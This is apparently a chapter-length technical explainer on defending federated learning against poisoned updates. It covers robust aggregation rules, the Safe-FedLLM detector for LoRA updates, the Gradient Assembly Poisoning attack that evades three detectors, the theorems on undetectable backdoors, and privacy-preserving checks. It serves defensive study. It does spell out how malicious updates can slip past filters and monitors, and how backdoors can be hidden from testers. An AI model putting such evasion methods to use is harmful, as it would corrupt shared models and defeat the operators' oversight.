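One gateway has reversed the change that the other nine asked for. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result behind this and the earlier −5.22 example. If the aggregator combines the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, an attacker who wants the result to be $U$ can send

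$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

The honest updates cancel and $U$ remains. This works for any number of parameters, and changing the weights prevents it only if the attacker's weight is zero.

The proof assumes that the attacker can see the other updates, which a contractor normally can't. But a rough guess of their sum is enough to bring the mean close to the attacker's target. If the contractor wants a mean of −1 and guesses that the other nine values add up to 8 when they actually add up to 9, it sends −18 and the mean is −0.9.

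### Rules that limit bad updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that one update can't control. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. One is the coordinate-wise median, which sorts the values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two when their number is even. In the example, the sorted list is −19 followed by nine 1s, so the median is 1.

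The trimmed mean removes a fraction $\beta$ of the values from each end and averages the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, it removes −19 and one of the 1s, and the remaining eight values average 1. The company has to choose $\beta$ at least as large as the share of attackers, so the rule doesn't work when attackers make up half or more.

Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If the company expects at most $f$ attackers among $n$ gateways, the aggregator does the following:

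1. It measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the others.

With $f = 1$, each honest update in the example has seven identical neighbours and scores 0. The attacker's update is 20 away from its neighbours and scores $7 \times 20^2 = 2{,}800$, so Krum returns the honest value, 1. The score counts only near neighbours because two attackers could otherwise cooperate, with one sending an extreme value to shift the group's centre and the other sending that new centre.

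Krum discards many honest updates because it keeps only one out of perhaps 100. A variant called Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

Norm clipping removes nothing. It applies the same kind of length limit as differential privacy, here called $\tau$, and then averages:

$$\Delta_i \;\rightarrow\; \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right).$$

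With $\tau = 2$, the −19 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.7. The attacker still has some influence, but the model moves in the right direction. A company that already uses differential privacy gets this protection without adding a step.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. If $g_0$ is the server's update and $g_i$ a gateway's, the rule is

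$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j} \sum_i t_i \, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i .$$

The cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. An update whose cosine with the server's update is negative gets no weight, and the rule rescales the others to the length of the server's update. If the server's own value is 1, the attacker's −19 gets a weight of 0 and the result is 1. Cao and colleagues call $t_i$ a trust score, but it applies to one update in one round, unlike the running score in the company's access policy.

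In tests on small networks, fewer than 100 clean examples were enough for this comparison. With 60% of the devices malicious, a digit-recognition model had an error rate of 4%. An attack designed for Krum, another defence, raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. Later attacks were more effective against such comparisons. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) reports that one malicious device in 100 could undermine defences based on similarity.

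### Honest gateways with unusual data

Suppose that two of the nine honest gateways serve stations that pump seawater. A vibration that indicates a worn bearing elsewhere indicates corrosion at these stations, so these two gateways' records push the parameter to −2. The other seven honest gateways still send 1, and the attacker still sends −19. The honest values average $(7 - 4)/9 = 0.33$.

| Rule | Result with nine similar gateways | Result with two seawater stations |
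|---|---|---|
| Average of honest gateways only | 1 | 0.33 |
| Plain average | −1 | −1.6 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1 | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean, three values off each end | 1 | 1 |
| Krum, expecting one attacker | 1 | 1 |
| Norm clipping at 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| FLTrust, with a server value of 1 | 1 | 1 |

The median, Krum and FLTrust give the same result as they would without the seawater stations, in FLTrust's case because its clean dataset has too few seawater records. The trimmed mean includes the stations if the company prepares for one attacker but excludes them if it prepares for three. Norm clipping always includes the seawater stations, along with the attacker.

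If this happens in every round, the two stations' corrections never reach the model. It never learns about seawater corrosion, and the stations keep receiving wrong diagnoses.

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on an image task with 1,000 devices whose data differed. Models trained with plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping each reached 86.6% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Most rules therefore reduced average accuracy little or not at all, but an average can hide failures on a small share of devices. If 2% of the water company's stations pump seawater and the model fails at all of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points.

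### What the proofs assume

The guarantees for these rules mostly rest on assumptions that exclude the seawater stations. Blanchard and colleagues require the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, and Krum needs $2f + 2 < n$. For ten gateways and one attacker, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient must also be less than about a fifth of that gradient's length. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best settings, so the guarantee can stop holding late in training even when every station has similar data.

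Yin and colleagues also assume that all the records come from one distribution. For a well-behaved class of problems, they show that no method can have an error smaller than roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $m$ machines hold $n$ records each and a fraction $\alpha$ of the machines are malicious. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which exists without any attack. With 100 machines, the two terms are equal when 10% are malicious. The trimmed mean comes close to this limit, which is reassuring for stations that really are alike.

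Treating each parameter separately can also lead to large errors in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions about the updates, the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This factor is 1,000 for a million-parameter adapter, and the best known methods avoid it.

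No aggregation rule can remove the difficulty with unusual data. Suppose eight gateways send 0 and two send 1. The two that sent 1 may be malicious, or they may be honest seawater stations while two of the gateways that sent 0 are malicious. The aggregator receives the same ten numbers in both cases. Returning 0 is correct in the first case, but in the second the honest average is $2/8 = 0.25$.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, turn this into a measure of robustness. For a rule $F$, they take the worst possible ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest updates:

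$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2} \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of honest gateways and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. In the example, the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, a ratio of one third, which equals $2/(10-4)$. The lower limit applies to every rule. Its square root gives the unavoidable error as a percentage of the honest gateways' spread. For 100 gateways, this is 35% with 10 attackers, 87% with 30 and 212% with 45.

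Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum's error has any such bound, although engineers had preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for years. When fewer than a third of the gateways are malicious, Multi-Krum's worst-case error is at least twice the unavoidable minimum.

The company can reduce the error by grouping similar stations, because the limit is proportional to the spread of the honest updates. For example, it could train a separate adapter for seawater stations. But attackers can take over a small group more easily, since ten malicious gateways that make up 1% of the fleet would make up half of a group of 20.

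Attackers can also hide malicious updates by keeping each one within the normal variation of honest updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this kind, including one in which the attackers all copy one honest device's update, so that its data counts several times. A filter that looks for unusual updates has no basis for rejecting an exact copy of an honest one.

### How many attackers to expect

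Whether these limits matter in practice depends on how many devices an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically assumed 20% to 50% of the devices were malicious. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that a realistic attacker could poison the data of at most 0.1% of devices, or break into 0.01% of them and write their updates directly.

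Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked ones, and then evade malware scanners. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion. Anyone with that much control over other people's phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust at the attack levels they consider realistic. Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices reduced accuracy on an image task from 86.6% to 85.1%. Direct manipulation of updates by 0.01% of devices reduced it to 82.9%, and reduced accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%. Many companies would object to a ten-point loss caused by one device in 10,000. The researchers' case for simple defences is stronger. With robust aggregation rules, even 1% of devices being malicious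 reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and norm clipping did as well as more elaborate methods. Limiting the number of records each device could contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

They studied only untargeted poisoning and assumed that the operator already blocked fake devices. Their conclusions therefore don't cover backdoors, which can succeed without lowering overall accuracy.

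Later papers have taken both sides. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) attributes part of the disagreement to confusion between two kinds of attacker, one who breaks into under 1% of real devices and one who registers many fake ones. Houmansadr also worked on the 2021 paper. The 2024 paper proposes a middle case in which the attacker takes over a few real devices and uses their data to make a larger number of fake ones more convincing. Its examples are security cameras and Wi-Fi routers, where criminals can buy access to devices that others have already hacked. *XFED* (2026) argues that silent malware could realistically give an attacker control of a significant share of the devices. Its attack doesn't need the infected devices to communicate, so a defender can't rely on detecting coordination between them.

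Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested poisoning under practical conditions and found it less stable and more dependent on the dataset than earlier studies had suggested. Random device selection accounts for some of the difference. If the server picks 10 of 100 devices per round, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance that at least four of them are picked. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they list, 11 offer no stated protection against poisoning, and most rely on plain averaging, though its widespread use is not evidence that it is safe.

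Random selection can also favour the attacker, because a filter must withstand the worst round as well as the typical one. *FedVal* (2023) considers rounds of 30 devices drawn from a population in which 10% are malicious. The chance that nine or more of the 30 are malicious is about 0.2% in any one round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is 87%. With 100 devices per round, the chance of reaching the same 30% share in a given round is about one in 40 million. The water company's large rounds therefore protect against scattered attackers.

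Researchers haven't settled the matter. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey from September, still describes federated learning as vulnerable. But the argument about phones mostly doesn't apply to the water company. In a fleet of 1,000 gateways, 0.1% is a single gateway. A contractor with 300 stations already has 30% without hacking anything, and one bug in a popular gateway model could expose a fifth of the fleet at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professional maintenance to deter poisoning among small groups of large organisations such as banks. Contracts should help here too, but the contractors have more to gain from a corrupted model than most banks would. The company should plan for its largest contractor turning dishonest, which would put the share of compromised gateways in the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues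 thought unrealistic for phones.

### A classifier for adapter updates

The older rules were mostly tested on small image networks. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, instead trained a detector for LoRA updates to language models. It looks at how the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer have changed since the start of training. It joins these changes into one long list of numbers, scales the list to length 1 to get $\tilde{x}$, and computes

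$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Tao and colleagues fit $a$ and $c$ before federated training begins, using updates they know to be benign or malicious. The aggregator multiplies each device's weight by a safety factor based on $s$, and skips the round if the average factor is below 0.2.

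The detector was tested in three versions. The step-level version examines every step of a device's training, and the client-level version examines only the final update. In the shadow-level version, each device also trains a second adapter only to supply updates to the detector. This adapter never enters the shared model, and its settings stay fixed as the shared model changes.

The main experiment ran for 100 rounds with ten devices, each holding 500 examples. Each round used three devices chosen at random. Three of the ten devices trained on harmful conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 handled safely on one pair of datasets, according to two automatic checks.

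| Method | Pattern check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no malicious devices | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Averaging | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 91.9 | 77.1 |

The shadow-level version found over 99% of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged under 1% of the honest ones. The client-level version found all the malicious updates but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 17% of the honest ones, depending on the data and the number of attackers. On a second model, Qwen2.5, the client-level version scored 69.0 on the pattern check for the same datasets, worse than an older filter's 80.6.

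The comparison puts the older rules at a disadvantage because each round had only three devices. Malicious devices were the majority in 18% of rounds, and no majority-based rule can work in those rounds. Krum's condition, $2f + 2 < n$, doesn't allow for even one attacker among three devices. A fair test would use more devices per round.

More seriously, the detector might not recognise an attack it hadn't seen. Tao and colleagues trained it on fresh examples from the same datasets that the malicious devices used, and they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. It also requires every device to start from the same random adapter, and they expect it to transfer poorly to other base models. The water company would have to collect examples of poisoned pump diagnoses in advance. If its honest examples came only from ordinary stations, the detector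 might also classify seawater stations as malicious.

The shadow-level version has a further weakness under zero trust because the device itself trains the second adapter, so the aggregator has to trust it to use the same records for both adapters. Attestation could provide evidence that the gateway runs the approved program. The extra adapter added only about five minutes to a two-and-a-half-hour training run, but it doubled GPU memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

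### When familiar parts make a bad product

Safe-FedLLM checks only $B$, although LoRA changes the model by the product $BA$. Many federated systems check and average the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately and never check their product. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, exploit this omission in an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning.

Scalars are enough to show the principle. Suppose one honest gateway sends the pair (1, 1) and another sends (−1, −1), so both products are 1. An attacker sends (1, −1). If filters check the first and second numbers separately, each of the attacker's numbers matches one that an honest gateway sent in the same position. But their product is −1, the opposite of the honest gateways' result.

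If every gateway starts from the same adapter, honest gateways are less likely to differ in sign like this, but the filter still doesn't check the quantity that changes the model.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on five language models, from GPT-2 to a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Two of the ten devices were malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The attackers didn't coordinate or see other devices' data. Three existing detectors almost completely missed them:

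| Detector | Malicious updates found | Honest updates wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on size | 0% | 0% |
| FoolsGold, which compares devices' updates | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spectral signatures, which look for unusual directions | 0% | 13.65% |

The damage varied a lot between models. On the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM, grammar errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3 on the paper's measure, and the share of openly malicious answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6%. On the largest LLaMA model, that share rose only from 3.1% to 5.1%, and the main measures of accuracy hardly changed. The paper's figures for BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer, are inconsistent. The abstract reports a drop of up to 14.5%, but the results show a drop of 25% for ChatGLM and a rise for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that separate checks miss the attack than it does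 of how much harm the attack causes.

The obvious remedy is to check the product. Dong and colleagues recommend this but warn that it gives up some of LoRA's efficiency, since the full product is much larger than the adapter. Many checks don't need the whole product, however. The similarity of two products, which Krum, norm clipping and FLTrust all rely on, is

$$\langle B_1A_1,\, B_2A_2 \rangle = \operatorname{tr}\!\big( (B_1^\top B_2)(A_2 A_1^\top) \big),$$

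where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. For a rank-8 adapter, both brackets are only 8 by 8. An update is the difference between a new product and an old one, and the same method works with matrices of 16 by 16. The company could also freeze $A$ and let the gateways train only $B$. The product would then depend on $B$ alone, though the adapter would be able to learn less.

Checking the product prevents attackers from hiding a harmful update this way, but a harmful product can still fall within the range seen in honest updates. Dong and colleagues also warn about small changes that add up across layers or over many rounds, which a check on one layer in one round would miss.

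### Whether any test can certify an update

It is tempting to hope for a test that proves an update harmless. The main argument against one comes from Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who published *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* in 2022. Applied to the shared pump model, it runs as follows:

1. An update is harmless only if the resulting model behaves acceptably on every input it might receive.
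2. Nobody can try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible log entries of 20 tokens.
3. A practical test therefore has to try a sample of inputs or look for suspicious patterns in the parameters.
4. A malicious trainer can turn a clean model into one with a backdoor such that no efficient tester who only queries the two models can find an input on which they differ.
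5. Such a test will therefore give both models the same verdict, except with negligible probability. If it passes the clean model, it passes the other one too.

The fourth step is the theorem, which concerns a backdoor that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature. Only the attacker has the signing key, so for anyone else, finding an input that activates the backdoor would amount to forging a signature.

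The theorem therefore assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do little to undermine the assumption about signatures, because the attacker can choose any scheme that is still secure. The assumption that the tester can only query the model is easier to challenge, because the aggregator can read every parameter and might notice a part of the model that verifies signatures.

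Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can read the parameters, but only in certain simple models with many randomly chosen parameters. The attacker draws these parameters from a slightly altered distribution, and telling it apart from the original would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. In one case, that problem is related to the lattices behind ML-DSA. The proof doesn't cover the transformer networks used in foundation models.

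Both results also concern a trainer who controls the whole model, as the supplier of the water company's base model does. A contractor controls only one update among 100, and its backdoor would have to fit into a rank-8 adapter and survive averaging with the other updates. The theorems don't show that this is possible. They rule out a test that works against every attacker and every model, but not tests that catch particular backdoors.

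Experiments suggest that such tests work against only a narrow range of attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues tested attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning against one another and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. They also found that harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training, so even a perfect test for poisoning could let a damaging update through.

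The company should still clip updates, check the products and test each new version on known cases, because these steps stop simple attacks. To reduce the harm from other attacks, it can limit what a backdoored model can do. For example, if a technician has to inspect the bearing before the company pays for a new pump, the inspection prevents an unnecessary purchase, though a hidden job code can still cause a wasted visit.

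## Checking updates that must stay secret

The checks described so far require the aggregator to read each update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that designers of robust rules usually assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop a device from sending a malicious update.

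### The conflict, premise by premise

1. To reject a bad update, the aggregator must base its decision on something about that update.
2. To protect the sender, the aggregator must learn nothing about the update beyond what the sum reveals.
3. Different sets of updates can have the same sum.
4. The aggregator therefore can't make the decision in the first premise with the information that the second allows.

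In the earlier example, nine gateways each sent 1 and an attacker sent −19, for a sum of −10. Ten honest gateways that each sent −1 would produce the same sum.

The argument is valid, but the second premise requires more secrecy than the contractors need. They don't want the cloud provider to read their updates, but they lose very little if it learns that an update is below a size limit. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes the conflict as one between hiding contributions and comparing statistics about them, which still allows checks that reveal only whether an update passes. In the 1980s, cryptographers proved that a group of machines can compute any function of their private inputs while revealing only the result. Some combinations of secrecy and inspection are therefore possible but resource-intensive, while others are impossible.

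| Aim | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reject bad updates using only the exact sum | No | Good and bad sets can have equal sums |
| Use Krum and keep every update secret | No | Krum's result is one gateway's complete update |
| Enforce a size limit on hidden updates | Yes, at some cost | Each gateway can prove that it obeys the limit |
| Compute a median or Multi-Krum on hidden updates | Yes, at a much higher cost | The machines must compare updates without reading them |
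| Distinguish an honest seawater station from a liar who sends the same numbers | No, even without secrecy | The updates are identical |

The aggregator also has to finish checking the updates before it obtains any sum. If it obtains the sum of 100 updates, rejects one and then obtains the sum of the other 99, it can subtract the second sum from the first to get the rejected update.

### Proving that an update is small

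A gateway can send a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update obeys a size limit. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added such proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) compares several such systems. EIFFeL can check general rules, but each device's work grows with the square of the number of devices. RoFL and one version of ACORN must abandon the round if a device disrupts it. Another version of ACORN can finish the round, but needs 9 to 13 exchanges when 1,000 devices take part. Armadillo needs three, but each device does about 1.6 times as much computation. Fewer exchanges would suit pump stations with poor mobile links.

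A round of Armadillo works roughly as follows, with a committee of gateways drawn at random beforehand:

1. Each gateway encrypts its update $x$ with a new random key $s$ and sends $y = As + e + \Delta x \pmod q$. Here $A$ is a public matrix, $e$ is a small random error, and $\Delta$ is a number large enough to keep the update distinguishable from the error.
2. The gateway splits $s$, which is much shorter than the update, into encrypted shares for the committee.
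3. It sends commitments to $s$ and $x$, which fix their values without revealing them. It also proves that it encrypted $x$ correctly, shared the right key and kept $x$ within the size limit.
4. The server drops any gateway whose proof fails and adds up the remaining messages.
5. Each committee member adds up its shares of the accepted gateways' keys. From these totals the server recovers the sum of the keys, removes it and rounds away the error, leaving the sum of the updates.

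The size proof relies on a theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To prove that $x$ is no longer than $B$, the gateway finds whole numbers that satisfy

$$B^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 .$$

Suppose $B = 10$, so $B^2 = 100$. If the update is (3, 5, −2), its squares add up to 38, and the remaining 62 equals $7^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 0^2$. If the update is (9, 7, 1), its squares add up to 131, which leaves −31, and a sum of squares cannot be negative.

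However, the arithmetic wraps around at $q$, so a cheater could instead look for four numbers whose squares add up to $q - 31$. At least one of those numbers would be about $\sqrt{q}/2$ or larger. A second proof rules this out by showing that all four are far smaller than that.

For an adapter, the limit should apply to the product $BA$, as the attack by Dong and colleagues showed. If the company freezes $A$, each gateway changes the model by $(\Delta B)A$, whose size is at most $\lVert \Delta B \rVert \, \lVert A \rVert$. Adding up the hidden $\Delta B$ matrices and multiplying by $A$ then gives the exact sum of the changes.

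Size proofs can take a lot of computation. RoFL's server needed about 20 seconds to check each device's update of 262,000 parameters. At that rate, 100 updates of a million parameters would take about two hours per round. Armadillo lets the server check many proofs together, so each additional device adds only a few milliseconds. Li and colleagues considered the poor scalability of zero-knowledge proofs a major obstacle in large federated systems. Batching removes part of that obstacle, but the gateways still have to produce the proofs.

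A more serious limitation is that Ma and colleagues prove secrecy only against a server that follows the protocol. A dishonest server could pass a committee member a gateway's share with a false commitment. The member's complaint would then reveal the key to that one encrypted share. Anyone who collects enough shares can rebuild the gateway's key. Ma and colleagues argue that RoFL and ACORN also lack a valid proof of secrecy against a malicious server once they add size checks. The lack of a proof doesn't amount to an attack on either system, but the contractors distrust the provider, so they shouldn't assume that it will follow the protocol.

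### What a small update can still do

Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors on two small image networks, with 30 or 40 devices taking part in each round. Without a limit on update size, a single malicious device could insert a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable limit stopped this, even when the attacker adapted to it.

An attacker who took part in every round could still make the models misclassify rare images despite the limit, such as European-style sevens and the planes of one airline. The backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds for the sevens and after 500 for the planes. Honest devices had few such images, so their updates did little to undo the change. The attack failed on common images unless a pattern of pixels was added to make them unusual.

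The researchers consider such persistence unlikely when a server chooses from hundreds of thousands of devices. But at the water company, a contractor with 300 of the 1,000 gateways would supply about 30 of the 100 updates in an average round. The secret job code from the backdoor example is also a rare input. The contractor could build up that backdoor slowly while every update carried a valid proof.

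### Several servers

In the two-server method described earlier, each gateway splits its update into two random-looking shares. Each server can add up its shares alone, but checking a size limit requires squares. If a value is the sum of the shares $a$ and $b$, its square is

$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2 ,$$

and neither server knows both numbers in the middle term. In an approach called Prio, the gateway therefore also sends each server a share of a proof, which the servers check by exchanging a few numbers. *PINE* (2023) cites an implementation in which such checks increased communication at least 16-fold, which would turn the gateway's 3 megabytes into 48. PINE's own size check adds only a few percent for long updates.

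The servers can also apply more elaborate rules. *FORTA* (2025) describes methods that compute distances between hidden updates and discard outliers. Comparing every pair among 100 updates of a million parameters each means computing almost five billion squared differences across 4,950 pairs. A larger number range reduces the risk of errors but adds overhead. If the servers learn the distances, they can tell which stations have similar faults.

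Rathee and colleagues reported in 2023 that ELSA, a two-server system, ran up to 305 times as fast as RoFL. ELSA achieves this speed by relying on the servers' owners to stay independent. If the owners combine their shares, even years later from stored copies, they can read every update without the gateways detecting it. Ma and colleagues object that an organisation can rarely isolate its own servers from one another convincingly, and that using outside servers adds work and risk. Secrecy requires only one honest server, but in a simple two-server system either server can falsify the result by changing its total.

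### An aggregator whose code devices can check

An aggregator inside a TEE can read every update and apply any of the usual checks at close to normal speed. The operator publishes the aggregator's program so that outsiders can confirm that it releases only the combined result. Devices check the program's attested hash, as they do with Apple's service. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), devices also check that the program started with acceptable settings.

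*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) presents Google's version, confidential federated computation, as a remedy for two weaknesses in earlier systems. Devices that distrust the operator have to add too much noise to their own updates, and multi-party computation scales poorly and is open to Sybil attacks. In Google's design, a device can allow only a fixed list of approved programs to use its upload. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains that a device can also upload its data and disconnect, because the devices in a round don't need to be online together. Stations that are rarely online will still contribute less to training.

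Google reported in 2025 that it was using the system to discover new words typed on Gboard. This shows that the design works in production, but counting words is much simpler than filtering poisoned adapters. *Federated Learning in Practice* also outlines a prototype for training large models this way.

Publishing the program makes the filter easier to evade, since a dishonest contractor can test updates against it in advance. The company could keep the filter's settings secret, but then honest contractors couldn't check whether they favoured somebody. Physical attacks on TEEs are a greater danger to secrecy, because one successful attack could expose the whole fleet's updates.

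### Robust rules on small groups

The aggregator can also divide 100 gateways into 20 groups of five, use masks within each group, and apply a median or trimmed mean to the 20 group averages. This keeps each gateway's individual update hidden from the aggregator and requires no additional proofs from the gateways.

Averaging updates in groups before applying a robust rule can help honest gateways with unusual data. In the earlier example, ordinary stations sent 1 and seawater stations sent −2. A group with four ordinary stations and one seawater station has an average of 0.4, which is closer than −2 to the other groups' averages. *ByzFL* (2025) includes this technique, called bucketing, among several that reduce variation between honest updates before a robust rule is applied.

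However, one attacker can spoil a whole group. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the gateways are malicious, the probability that a random group of $g$ contains no attacker is about $(1-\alpha)^g$. The median is reliable only if most groups are free of attackers. On average, this condition holds for groups of up to 68 gateways when 1% are malicious and up to six when 10% are. If 30% are malicious, which is the largest contractor's share, even groups of two are too large.

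Grouping gateways by contractor would confine a dishonest contractor to its own groups. If the groups were equal in size, a contractor with 30% of the gateways could spoil only 30% of the groups. But the provider would then learn the combined updates of each contractor's groups, and a rival might pay for that information.

Small groups also give each gateway less privacy. If four gateways in a group of five collude with the provider, they can work out the fifth's update. Differential privacy also adds more noise when there are more groups. If each of twenty group sums carries enough noise to hide one gateway, the overall average has about 4.5 times as much noise as it would with a single sum. *DSFL* (2025) combines group-based secure aggregation with two servers.

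### Choosing between the four

| Approach | What it checks | Who must be honest | Cost to a device | Largest model tested | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Usually the size of each update | A server that follows the protocol, and most devices | Commitments and proofs covering every parameter | 262,000 parameters in the timings by Lycklama and colleagues | Small malicious updates over many rounds |
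| Two servers | Size, or other rules at a higher cost | One server for secrecy, both for a correct result | A few percent more data with *PINE* | Small networks in ELSA's comparison with RoFL | Secret collusion |
| TEE | Any rule that an ordinary server can apply | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | One attestation check and one encrypted upload | Word discovery in production; similar hardware has run a model with 229 billion parameters | One attack exposes every update |
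| Small groups | The sum of each group | Enough gateways to keep most groups clean | Masks shared with a few other gateways | Small image networks | Attackers spread across the groups |

The two servers already recommended for secrecy, plus a limit on the size of each update, would also suit the water company best here. The gateways would do little extra work, and size limits worked well against untargeted poisoning in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Each server could also run in a TEE at a different site, so that the two operators would have to break the protections on their own hardware before they could combine the shares.

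### Proving that training followed the program

A gateway could also prove that it computed its update with the approved training program, either through hardware attestation or with a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of hardware. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to every stage of a LoRA training step: running the model, computing the gradients and changing the adapter. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, handles models with up to 13 billion parameters.

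Most of the calculation consists of matrix products, whose entries are long sums. The sumcheck method lets a verifier check a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the prover must answer with a short formula consistent with its previous answer. A false sum has only a tiny probability of passing every round.

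Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the ratio were the same on a gateway, ten minutes of training would require about a week of proving. A proof for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. Another system they list, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step but uses two to four such GPUs. These requirements might suit a data centre that trains on a customer's behalf, but they far exceed what a pump station can provide.

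*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the model's parameters before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tailor the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. But the proof doesn't show which data or method produced the model, and a backdoor would go unnoticed unless the auditor happened to include its trigger. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

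### Proving which model answered

A gateway that queries the model server can't tell from the answer whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) cites this as one reason for developing FlashProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports a ratio between 41 and 50 for a different system, at a price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

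The table gives recent proving times. The systems use different hardware and prove different things, so their times aren't directly comparable. FlashProve's time comes from *Maverick* (2026).

| What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA training step (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| A model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Liang and colleagues |
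| One pass over 2,048 tokens (zkLLM, 2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
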